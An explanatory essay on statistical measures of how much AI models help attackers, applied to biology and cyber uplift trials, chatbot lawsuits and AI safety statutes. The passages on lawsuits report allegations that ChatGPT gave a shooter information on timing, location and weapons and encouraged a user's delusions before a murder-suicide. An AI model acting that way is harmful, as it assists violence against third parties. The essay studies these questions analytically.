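A model can also cause an attacker to fail, even when its answers are correct. The attacker may spend weeks on a more ambitious plan than they would have attempted alone. Conversations with the model leave a record, and a company that notices them can block the account or call the police, stopping someone who would have gone undetected with library books. Trials in which volunteers work on a stand-in task don't measure these effects.

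Monotonicity is therefore unlikely to hold exactly. It probably comes closer to holding for 2026 models, which avoid some of the earlier models' mistakes. A higher success rate with the model does not show that monotonicity holds, because p1 also exceeds p0 in population 2, where the model causes 31 people in 100 to fail who would have succeeded without it.

How much a violation matters depends on the task. When 55% of people succeed without the model (p0) and 69% succeed with it (p1), the probability of necessity rises from 0.20 to 0.25 if the model causes 3 people in 100 to fail who would otherwise have succeeded. When the success rate is 5% both with and without the model, causing 2 in 100 to fail in this way raises it from 0 to 0.40. For given success rates, the attributable fraction is the lowest possible value of the probability of necessity, so a developer who quotes it as the answer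 may be understating the model's part in the harm.

Data can sometimes show that monotonicity is false. If a model never causes anyone to fail who would have succeeded without it, people who are free to use it must succeed at least as often as the same people would if nobody had it. In the earlier example, half the attackers used the model, and 40% of all the attackers succeeded. If a trial found that 45% of them would have succeeded without the model, the model must have caused some of them to fail, unless the trial recruited a different kind of person. Tian and Pearl derived this check, and passing it does not prove monotonicity.

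### Narrowing the range

Investigators usually know more about an attacker than whether they had the model. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived narrower bounds by using covariates, traits researchers record about each participant. Suppose half the people in the invented trial had technical training, and success with the model rises from 90% to 98% among the trained and from 20% to 40% among the untrained. The overall rates are still 55% and 69%.

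| Group | Success without and with the model | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, training unknown | 55%, 69% | 0.20 to 0.65 |
| Everyone, using data on training | 55%, 69% | 0.20 to 0.36 |
| Trained | 90%, 98% | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| Untrained | 20%, 40% | 0.50 to 1 |

The upper bound for the whole group falls because only 10% of the trained people would fail without the model, so the model can't have been necessary for many of them. The bounds for a particular attacker change even more. The model was almost certainly unnecessary if the attacker was trained, but there is at least a 50% chance that an untrained attacker needed it.

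Covariates can also reveal an effect that does not show up in the average. Suppose 5% succeed in each arm overall, but the model raises success among untrained people from 1% to 7% and lowers it among trained people from 9% to 3%. Using the subgroup rates raises the lower bound for the whole group from 0 to 0.60. However, a trial would need thousands of participants to measure such small rates in each subgroup, and researchers who check many subgroups will find some differences by chance.

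Knowing how the model helps can also narrow the range. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Dawid, Murtas and Musio, 2014) studies exposures that work entirely through an intermediate step, as in the two-step attack from the previous section. In that example, 80% of attackers have a workable plan without the model and 96% have one with it, and half of those with a plan succeed. Success therefore rises from 40% to 48%. Those two success rates alone allow any probability of necessity from 0.17 to 1. But the data on plans show that the model can only matter to the 20% who would have had no plan, and at most half of them could succeed. If having a plan and being able to carry it out are unrelated, h is at most 10%, so the probability of necessity is between 0.17 and 0.10/0.48, or about 0.21.

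*Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) extends this approach to analysts who know only some of the causal relationships. Each fact they know rules out some mixes of types, and a linear program finds the smallest and largest probabilities that the remaining mixes allow.

Researchers who want a single number have to assume more. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) develops estimates under monotonicity and, alternatively, under conditional independence, and notes that both assumptions may fail in practice. Conditional independence means that, among people with the same recorded traits, success with the model is unrelated to success without it. If this held for everyone in the invented trial, the probability of necessity would be 1 − p0, or 0.45. It probably doesn't hold, since people who can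 succeed alone are likely to do better with the model too. If the two outcomes are positively related in this way, 0.45 becomes an upper limit, which is tighter than 0.65 and requires a fairly modest assumption.

### Necessary, sufficient, or both

The probability of necessity concerns people who had the model and succeeded. Tian and Pearl define two related quantities for other groups. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that someone who failed without the model would have succeeded with it. It equals h/(1 − p0). The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is the chance that a person picked at random would succeed with the model and fail without it, which is h. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) calls such a person a "Responder".

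| Quantity | Bounds in the invented trial | Value under monotonicity | Measure it then equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity | 0.20 to 0.65 | 0.20 | Attributable fraction |
| Probability of sufficiency | 0.31 to 1 | 0.31 | Causal power |
| Probability of necessity and sufficiency | 0.14 to 0.45 | 0.14 | Risk difference |

If we assume monotonicity, three of the measures in the previous section are therefore probabilities about individuals. In a trial, they are lower bounds on those probabilities even without this assumption.

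The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency can differ greatly. On task A in the previous section, where success rises from 1% to 5%, the probability of necessity is at least 0.80 and the probability of sufficiency is between 0.04 and 0.05. Most people who succeed with the model needed it, but giving it to someone who failed without it will rarely be enough for them to succeed. On task C, where success rises from 90% to 99%, the probability of sufficiency is at least 0.90 but the probability of necessity is about 0.09 to 0.10. Nearly all of the few people who would have failed without the model succeed with it, but most people who succeed with it would have succeeded anyway.

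A hard task thus gives a narrow range for the probability of sufficiency and often a wide one for the probability of necessity. The narrow range helps a developer who is deciding whether to release a model and needs to know how many currently unsuccessful attackers it would enable. Tian and Pearl note that policymakers may also want the probability of sufficiency when they ask how dangerous an exposure is to people who are still healthy. A court looking back at one successful attack needs the probability of necessity, which is much harder to estimate precisely.

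### Excess cases and caused cases

In the late 1980s, the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins objected to treating the excess number of cases as the number that an exposure caused. One reason the two numbers differ is that the model can cause some people to fail who would have succeeded without it. The excess is the number of successes the model caused minus the number it prevented, so it can be small even when the model caused and prevented many.

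Greenland and Robins put more weight on timing. An exposure may bring forward a disease that the person would have developed later anyway. Suppose that 10 out of 100 attackers would succeed within a year without the model, and 12 succeed with it. The excess is 2, and the attributable fraction is 2/12, or about 0.17. Suppose also that the model let the other 10 attack in March instead of September. These 10 attacks don't count as excess cases at the end of the year, because they would have happened by then without the model. But the model was necessary for all 10 to happen in March, and the people killed in March might have been elsewhere in September. If cases that the model brought forward count as caused, the caused fraction is 12/12.

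Anyone who gives a probability of necessity has to specify the harm. "An attack at some point this year" and "this attack, on this day, with these victims" are different outcomes with different probabilities of necessity. A trial that records only who finished by the deadline can't supply the second probability, because it doesn't identify people who would have finished anyway but finished sooner with the model.

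Tian and Pearl accept a broader version of the objection, citing Robins and Greenland. Even without confounding, the probability of causation depends on how causes produce the effect, which can't be determined from success rates, so Tian and Pearl report bounds on that probability.

### The doubling rule

In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If "caused" means that the harm would not have happened otherwise, the probability of necessity has to exceed one half. This is why courts applying the doubling rule look for a risk ratio above 2.

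The rule that a risk ratio above 2 makes causation more likely than not is cautious, because the probability of necessity can't be below the attributable fraction if the comparison is fair. But a court makes a mistake if it reverses the rule and treats a ratio below 2 as proof that causation is unlikely. In the invented trial, the risk ratio is 0.69/0.55, or about 1.25, but the probability of necessity could be as high as 0.65, so the data don't prove either side's case. Greenland's paper on the rule, cited in *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024), describes it in the title as "a methodologic error that has become a social problem".

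A population ratio can also be wrong for an individual attacker. In the trial split by training, the ratio is 2 for untrained people and about 1.09 for trained people. A court that applied the overall ratio of 1.25 to an untrained attacker would use the wrong figure, however large the trial was. The two sides would then dispute which group the attacker belonged to, and each would probably propose the group that helped its case.

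The rule also makes liability all or nothing. Under monotonicity, a model with a risk ratio of 1.9 was necessary for 47% of the successful attacks by its users, and one with a ratio of 2.1 for 52%. If courts relied on the ratio alone, the first developer would pay for none of the attacks and the second for all of them, even though no experiment of ordinary size could distinguish the two models.

### "But for" and "substantial factor"

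Under the traditional legal test, a defendant's conduct caused a harm if the harm would not have occurred *but for* that conduct. This is close to the probability of necessity, except that the law compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had acted properly. In an uplift trial, the control arm has no model. A claimant who says that a developer should have added better safeguards needs to compare the model as released with the same model plus those safeguards. If the safer model had refused, an attacker might have rephrased the request or used a search engine, so the missing safeguards probably have a smaller effect than the whole model. A trial that measured the whole model's effect could therefore overstate the claimant's case.

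California's test in negligence cases is whether the defendant's conduct was a *substantial factor* in bringing about the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (Ayanian, 2026) traces this test to *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, a 1991 decision. It usually leads to the same result as the but-for test. The two can differ when two causes act together and either would have been enough, as when two fires merge and burn down a house. Neither fire was necessary, so the but-for test would excuse both people who set them, but a court can still find that each fire was a substantial factor.

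Unlike the second fire, a search engine that the attacker never opened played no part in what happened. It is closer to the assassin who waited with a gun while the king drank poison. The model gave the help, and the defence is that something else would have given it. The same defence can be made when several AI models could each have helped. No formula can settle how much weight a court should give this defence, because people can agree on the probabilities and still disagree about responsibility.

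### Causation in the chatbot lawsuits

Several lawsuits over violence by chatbot users have raised these questions since 2025. Ayanian expects causation to be the deciding issue in the negligence and wrongful-death claims, and expects the outcomes to depend heavily on the facts of each case. John Wihbey, a professor of media and technology quoted in Northeastern University's *Can an AI chatbot be held liable in cases of death?* (2026), doubts that claimants can easily prove how a technology harmed a particular person.

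The dispute closest to the probability of necessity concerns the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, which killed two people. Martin (2026) reports in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* that the widow of one victim sued OpenAI in May 2026. State authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the shooter information about timing, location and weapons. A company spokesman replied that the information "could be found broadly across public sources on the internet", which amounts to saying that the model was unnecessary.

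The reply is relevant but incomplete. The information being public does not show that the shooter would have looked for it, found it and recognised that it mattered. Even if he could have got it only from ChatGPT, he might have carried out the attack without it. The claimant needs to show that ChatGPT's help was necessary for the deaths, not just for obtaining the information. OpenAI's request to dismiss the suit relies on other grounds. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack.

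Florida's attorney general has also sued under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, alleging that mass shooters have been "aided and abetted" because of OpenAI's conduct. This is a weaker causal claim than necessity, because in the ordinary sense of the word, someone can aid a crime that would have happened anyway.

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district mainly blame OpenAI for not telling the police about a user who later killed eight people. The shooting took place in British Columbia in February 2026, eight months after OpenAI closed the shooter's account over conversations about gun violence. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI wants all 41 suits dismissed, arguing that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that the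 company had no duty to warn. If the cases go ahead, the but-for question will be whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. That depends on what the police would have done, which uplift trials do not measure.

Other claimants say that a chatbot changed what the user wanted to do. Relatives of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, blame ChatGPT for encouraging his delusions. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause one suit because a related case was under way in a state court, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). Seeborg wrote that whether the model caused the mother's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it caused the suicide, as quoted in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming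 ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death. The same conversations can be necessary for one death and not for the other, so each death needs its own probability of necessity.

In a filing in the lawsuit over the suicide of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI said that ChatGPT did not cause his death and that he had shown significant risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In effect, the company is saying that p0, the risk without the model, was already high. A higher p0 lowers the attributable fraction if p1, the risk with the model, stays the same. But a chatbot may also affect a vulnerable person more strongly, which would raise p1, so a history of risk doesn't by itself show that the attributable fraction is low.

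Uplift trials are of limited use in cases about motive. Researchers give every participant a task, so p0 and p1 are chances of success for people who are already trying. If someone attacks only because a chatbot persuaded them to, the chatbot was necessary for the harm even if it gave no technical help. Evidence about the individual, such as what they had written, searched for and planned before the conversations began, would be more useful to a court.

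### What the AI statutes require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines this as "a foreseeable and material risk". According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the risk must be that the developer's work on the model or use of it "will materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, which is a weaker causal test than "but for". New York adopted the same wording when it amended its law in 2026. Both laws also cover property damage of more than $1 billion, and both require the harm to arise from a single incident. The shootings in the lawsuits are far below this scale.

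A model can contribute materially to a harm that would have happened anyway. In the invented trial, all 69 people who succeeded with the model might have relied on it for important steps, although under monotonicity only 14 of them needed it. The RAISE Act's definitions don't explain "materially contribute" or give a probability or risk ratio that would satisfy it. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) doesn't preserve the distinction between contributing to a harm and causing it. It summarises the California definition as a risk that use of the model "could cause" the harm.

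The exclusions also use a test resembling necessity. The RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, doesn't count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that the public could already get in much the same form without a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). SB 53 also excludes risks from publicly accessible information, according to Goodwin. OpenAI's reply about the Florida shooting uses the same reasoning.

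The exclusion covers only information, but a harm can depend on the model even when all the information is public. An attacker might still need the model to choose among the facts in a weapons plan, put them in order and correct mistakes. The New York law lists "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as one way a model can create catastrophic risk, and such assistance can go well beyond repeating public facts. A developer that dismissed this help because each fact was available elsewhere would be reading the exclusion too broadly.

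The New York law also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, "if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm". Here too, the law sets no numerical threshold, so a court would have to decide what counts as material.

Most of these provisions concern harms that a model might contribute to in the future. But the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. They must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of obtaining facts that support a reasonable belief that it has. That is too short for a new trial, so a developer will have to judge the model's contribution from its logs and other evidence it already has.

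The Act doesn't give victims a right to sue over violations, and it preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible. The state's attorney general can seek penalties when a large developer fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes false statements or breaks its own safety framework. The attorney general doesn't have to prove that the model caused a death for any of these violations. Victims who want compensation have to rely on other law, such as negligence, and prove causation.

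## What do trials that count successes show under each measure?

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran an eight-week laboratory trial of whether AI models help novices with hands-on biology. It was the largest randomised trial of that question when Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. In cell culture, one of the trial's five tasks, the success rates were nearly the same as in the last section's invented trial, where success rose from 55% to 69%. Because the real trial counted successes, we can calculate every measure from its results.

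### The Active Site trial

Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, so participants had to find the methods and choose the materials themselves. They could try each task as often as they liked. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models before the researchers assigned them to groups. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests, so the results don't reflect the protection those filters give.

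Three of the tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) made up the core sequence, which stands in for making a virus from scratch. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was the difference between the two groups in the share of people who completed all three.

| Task | Success without and with models | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio* | Attributable fraction* | Causal power* | Probability of necessity* |
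|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 6.6%, 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.78 | −0.27 | −0.01 | 0 to 1 |
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 77.6%, 81.8% | 4.2 points | 1.05 | 1.30 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| Cell culture | 55.3%, 68.8% | 13.6 points | 1.25 | 1.79 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.65 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4%, 15.6% | −2.8 points | 0.85 | 0.82 | −0.18 | −0.03 | 0 to 1 |
| Virus production | 11.8%, 18.2% | 6.3 points | 1.54 | 1.65 | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.35 to 1 |
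| RNA measurement | 6.6%, 10.4% | 3.8 points | 1.58 | 1.65 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.37 to 1 |
| "Typical" task, pooled estimate | not stated | depends on baseline | 1.42 | depends on baseline | 0.30 | depends on baseline | at least 0.30 |

Hong and colleagues published the differences and risk ratios. The columns with an asterisk are new calculations from the success counts. The attributable fraction is negative for the core sequence and cloning, where the group with models did worse. For these two, Cheng's formula for prevention gives 0.21 and 0.15. The bounds on the probability of necessity treat the observed rates as exact, so the true uncertainty is larger than the bounds show.

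Models helped most with RNA measurement according to the risk ratio, and most with cell culture according to the difference. The ratio of 1.58 for RNA measurement comes from 8 successes with models and 5 without. Cell culture had 53 successes with models and 42 without.

No difference in the table is statistically significant. The difference for cell culture came closest, with a P value of 0.059. If the models had no effect, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable because people decided whether to keep attending after the random assignment, and the models may have affected their decision.

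### Three summaries of the same results

The trial supports three statements that can sound contradictory: the models made no statistically significant difference, they raised success about 1.4-fold, and they are unlikely to have raised it more than 2.6-fold.

Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people completed the core sequence, which 4 of 77 did with models and 5 of 76 did without. This result doesn't depend on the choice of measure, because equal success rates give a difference of 0 and make both ratios 1, and the test they used works directly on the counts. The models may still have had an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so they could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

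The 1.4-fold figure comes from an analysis that the researchers added after seeing how few people had finished. They fitted one statistical model to all five tasks, allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between people, so each task's estimate also depended on results from the others. For the core sequence, this gave an estimated risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. (If the statistical model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this interval.) Fewer people finished the core sequence with AI models than without them, but the results on the separate tasks pulled the estimate above 1. For a "typical" task of this kind, including ones not in the trial, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1.

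The absolute gain from a ratio of 1.42 depends on the baseline. It would raise completion of the core sequence from 6.6% to 9.3%, or about 3 percentage points, and success at cell culture from 55% to 78%, or 23 points. Success at pipetting would rise from 78% to 110%, which is impossible, so the ratio can't be the same for every task. *Novice Uplift?*, a newsletter post on the computer-based biology study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, makes a similar point about a reported 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, noting that accuracy was only 5% without models and 17% with them.

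The upper limit of 2.6 is also a ratio. If 6.6% of people succeed without the model, a 2.62-fold effect adds about 11 percentage points. If 1 in 10,000 do, it adds fewer than 2 successes per 10,000 attempts. Hong and colleagues describe the likely uplift as modest, which is reasonable for the ratio, but a policymaker would need the baseline success rate to judge how many extra successes it allows. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, gives the range as "between 0.69x and 2.4x", which is the pooled interval for the core sequence.

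The choice of scale also affects whether the models helped some people more than others. Hong and colleagues looked for such differences in cell culture by comparing odds ratios and found no clear evidence of any. But people who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed, so the same effect on everyone's odds would change their probabilities of success by different amounts. If the odds ratio were 1.79 for everyone, someone with a 20% chance of success would gain 11 percentage points, while someone with a 90% chance would gain only 4.

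### Were the forecasters wrong?

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% would complete the core sequence without models and 40.4% with them. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%.

| | Success without and with models | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
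| Planning assumption | 18.8%, 40.4% | 21.6 points | 2.15 | 2.93 |
| Forecast | 12%, 27% | 15 points | 2.25 | 2.71 |
| Trial result | 6.6%, 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Trial's 95% interval | | −9.9 to 6.9 points | 0.24 to 2.62 | 0.20 to 3.02 |

The predicted risk ratios, like the column with an asterisk, are new calculations. Both predicted differences are far outside the trial's interval for the difference, but both predicted ratios are inside its interval for the ratio. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many people would finish, and so how many extra successes the models would produce, but the trial doesn't rule out their belief that models would roughly double the success rate.

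Virus production shows the same contrast. The planners expected success to rise from 42% to 63%, a difference of 21 points and a ratio of 1.5. In the trial it rose from 12% to 18%, a difference of 6 points and a ratio of 1.54. The effect was therefore less than a third of what they expected when measured as a difference, but almost exactly what they expected when measured as a ratio. The close match in ratios may be luck, since the trial had only 14 successes against 9.

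Low success also reduced the trial's *power*, the probability that it would detect an effect of a given size. Under the planning assumption, about 75 people in each group would have given 90% power. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with only 6.6% of the control group succeeding, the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% to detect an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 would mean a rise from 6.6% to 12.3%, so the trial would probably have missed a near doubling of the success rate.

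The lower baseline's effect on the trial's power depends on whether we hold the difference or the ratio fixed. By a new approximate calculation, power would have risen to about 97% if models had still added 21.6 percentage points to the success rate, but fallen to about 45% if they had still multiplied it by 2.15. Researchers who say that a trial could detect "the expected effect" need to say whether they expect the difference or the ratio to stay the same.

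### Tight differences and loose ratios

The core sequence and cell culture results come from the same participants, but which result is more precise depends on the measure. The interval for the difference is narrower for the core sequence (17 points wide) than for cell culture (30 points). The interval for the ratio is much wider for the core sequence, where the top is 11 times the bottom, than for cell culture, where the top is 1.7 times the bottom.

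The formulas for the standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies by chance, explain the contrast. Let n0 and n1 be the numbers of people without and with the model, and x0 and x1 the numbers who succeed. Then

standard error of the difference = √[p0(1 − p0)/n0 + p1(1 − p1)/n1]

standard error of the logarithm of the ratio ≈ √[1/x0 − 1/n0 + 1/x1 − 1/n1]

When success is rare, p0 and p1 are close to zero, so the first formula gives a small value. The second depends mostly on the number of successes, and it gives a large value here because 1/4 and 1/5 are large. The researchers would have needed about 1,900 people in each group to estimate the ratio for the core sequence as precisely as the ratio for cell culture.

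Active Site acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result. If one more person had finished with models and one fewer without them, the risk ratio would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79. The difference would have moved only from −1.4 to +1.2 points.

The separate tasks also suggest that the result for the core sequence is fragile. If success at one task were unrelated to success at the others, the rates on the three core tasks would imply that 1.2% of people finish all three without models and 2.0% with them, a ratio of 1.6. The observed rates were higher in both groups, which makes sense if capable people tend to succeed at several tasks. But the observed ratio was below 1, and because only nine people finished across both groups, the trial can't show whether models reduced people's chances of combining the tasks.

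The ratio is undefined when nobody in the control group succeeds, because calculating it requires dividing by zero. If 3 of 77 people succeed with models and 0 of 76 succeed without them, the difference is 3.9 points, with an interval from about −2 to 11, but there is no ratio to report. A common correction is to add 0.5 to every count of successes and failures, which gives a ratio of 6.9. Adding 0.1 instead gives 31. A corrected ratio reported alone therefore mostly reflects the amount added, whereas the difference stays between 3.8 and 3.9 points with either correction.

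If nobody succeeds in either group of a 153-person trial, the estimated difference is 0, with an interval of about 5 percentage points each way. This rules out a model that lets one novice in ten succeed. But the same result could easily occur if the model had raised the chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. That hundredfold increase would matter a great deal for a harm that could kill thousands of people.

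### What the transcripts suggest about newer models

In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and from RAND re-examined the trial's records. They looked closely at the cloning task, where slightly fewer people had succeeded with models than without. People first plan the task, which they can do entirely on a computer, and then work at the bench.

Of the 77 people with models, 60 got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis classed 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people finished. The participants' notebooks showed that many had requested wrong materials along with the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had an approach in their last attempt that could have worked. Success at the bench may therefore have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56), which makes it less likely that poor bench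 skills were the main obstacle.

These counts allow a rough estimate of the difference better advice might have made. Suppose a newer model had given all 60 people a workable approach, and 41% of them had then succeeded at the bench. About 25 of the 77 would have finished, or 32%, compared with 18% in the control group. The risk difference would be about +14 points instead of −3, and the ratio about 1.75 instead of 0.85. These estimates are probably too high, because people who settled on a bad plan may also have been less capable at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues note that nobody can tell how many of them would have failed anyway.

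Even so, the calculation shows that planning mistakes alone could explain why no large effect appeared. Newer models avoid several of those mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues also found that older models performed much worse on poorly written requests, which novices are likely to write. The pooled ratio of 1.42 and its upper limit of 2.62 are therefore poor guides to the effect of current models. Hong and colleagues warned against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

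### How an odds ratio of 4.7 became "five times more likely"

A study by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) seems to have found a much larger effect. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that non-experts who used AI models to write laboratory plans for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), compared with people who had only the internet. The study converted grades into successes and failures by counting a plan as feasible if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

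Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that models make it "almost five times more likely" that a non-expert can write a feasible plan. That treats the odds ratio as a risk ratio, but the two are close only if hardly anyone succeeded without a model. The article also said that UK AISI had tested this ability in a real laboratory, but the institute had checked only selected plans there.

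UK AISI presents the odds ratio without the two success rates, so readers can't convert it. If they knew p0, they could use the formula

risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − p0 + p0 × odds ratio)

The table applies it to an odds ratio of 4.7 with several assumed baselines.

| Assumed success without the model | Implied success with it | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Attributable fraction | Causal power |
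|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 3.5 points | 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 34% | 24 points | 3.4 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| 30% | 67% | 37 points | 2.2 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 82% | 32 points | 1.6 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 95% | 15 points | 1.2 | 0.16 | 0.75 |

If half of the internet group wrote a feasible plan, people with models were about 1.6 times as likely to do so. The odds ratio is nearly three times this risk ratio, so "almost five times more likely" would be the wrong description of the effect. The effect could still be important, since 32 percentage points is a large gain.

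UK AISI's 4.7 and Active Site's pooled estimate of 1.42 differ partly because the first is an odds ratio and the second is a risk ratio. Converted to a risk ratio, UK AISI's result would be 1.6 if the baseline were 50%, which is close to Active Site's, but 4.5 if the baseline were 1%. The studies also measured different things, since UK AISI asked people to write a plan and Active Site asked them to do the work.

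UK AISI also reports that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. The first finding gives p1 without p0, so it doesn't measure uplift. The second may partly reflect motivation, because keener people probably ask more questions. In the Active Site trial, heavier use of the models did not reliably predict success at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73).

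### A pilot with ten people

The largest ratios come from the smallest laboratory trial. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States gave ten employees without laboratory experience a standard three-day task. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 completed it, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

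New calculations give a difference of 40 percentage points, a risk ratio of 3, an odds ratio of 6, an attributable fraction of 0.67 and a causal power of 0.50. If the observed rates were the true rates, the probability of necessity would be at least 0.67. But if the model had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this favourable about a quarter of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −16 to 73 points.

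The researchers let people who failed try again after brief guidance from an expert. Four of the five people with the model then succeeded in at least one of their two attempts. For the control group, the paper describes one additional success, which would make two of five, but gives the total as three of five. This one-person difference changes the risk ratio from 2 to 1.33.

The Los Alamos researchers don't think larger samples are the answer. They argue that people's aptitude and motivation vary too much for formal significance tests to make sense in such studies, and that researchers should record in detail where each person gets stuck. The reanalysis of the Active Site transcripts supports keeping detailed records, because notebooks revealed an obstacle that didn't show up in the success counts. The argument against significance tests is weaker, because random assignment is meant to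 deal with variation between people, and without a reasonably large sample nobody can tell whether the next ten volunteers would show the opposite result.

They also recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete. A low p0 leaves plenty of room for improvement and makes the difference more precise. But it makes the ratio unstable or undefined, and the benefit disappears if nearly everyone with the model also fails, as happened on Active Site's core sequence. The researchers also recommend tasks with stages that people can attempt separately, which reduces this problem.

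### A later trial of cyber attacks

RAND had the same difficulty in a larger trial, which UK AISI commissioned. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Participants worked through three chains of cybersecurity challenges, each representing a complete attack. Nearly all of them failed to finish the harder chains, with or without AI. With so few successes, we can put a limit on the difference for those chains but learn almost nothing about the ratio.

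On the easiest chain, models raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. RAND's estimates for completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, but RAND suggested that the gap might reflect "skill-levelling", in which AI helps less skilled people more.

The skill-levelling interpretation depends partly on the measure, and RAND's summary gives the gains but not the success rates. Suppose the models raised success from 10% to 28% among novices and from 90% to 95% among technical participants. The risk ratio would be 2.8 for novices and 1.06 for the technical group, which fits skill-levelling. But causal power would be 0.20 for novices and 0.50 for the technical group, because the models would have removed a fifth of the novices' failures and half of the technical group's. The technical group would have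 gained only 5 percentage points because few of them needed help, and they could gain more on a harder chain that more of them failed without a model.

Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. So Aguirre and colleagues tested models with their refusals in place, while Active Site had removed the classifiers. A smaller effect in the cyber trial could come from harder tasks, less useful models or better safeguards, and converting both results to the same measure would not show which explanation is right.

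## Can the measures be applied to scores, time saved and share of work?

Every measure so far is calculated from two success rates, but many studies don't report success rates. Some report graders' average scores or the time people took, and reports on real attacks may give the share of the work that the AI did. Dividing one of these numbers by another often gives a result that means less than it seems to.

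### Scores and the missing zero

Suppose graders mark attack plans out of 100, and the average is 20 without the model and 50 with it. The graders then add 20 points' worth of questions that everyone gets right.

| | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original marking | 20 | 50 | 30 points | 2.5 |
| With 20 easy points added | 40 | 70 | 30 points | 1.75 |

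The model helps exactly as much as before, but the ratio has dropped from 2.5 to 1.75. A ratio is meaningful only if the scale has a *true zero*, a point where there is none of the thing being measured. Time and money have a true zero, but temperature in Celsius doesn't, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. Someone who scores zero on a set of questions has earned no points, but may still know a good deal about the subject.

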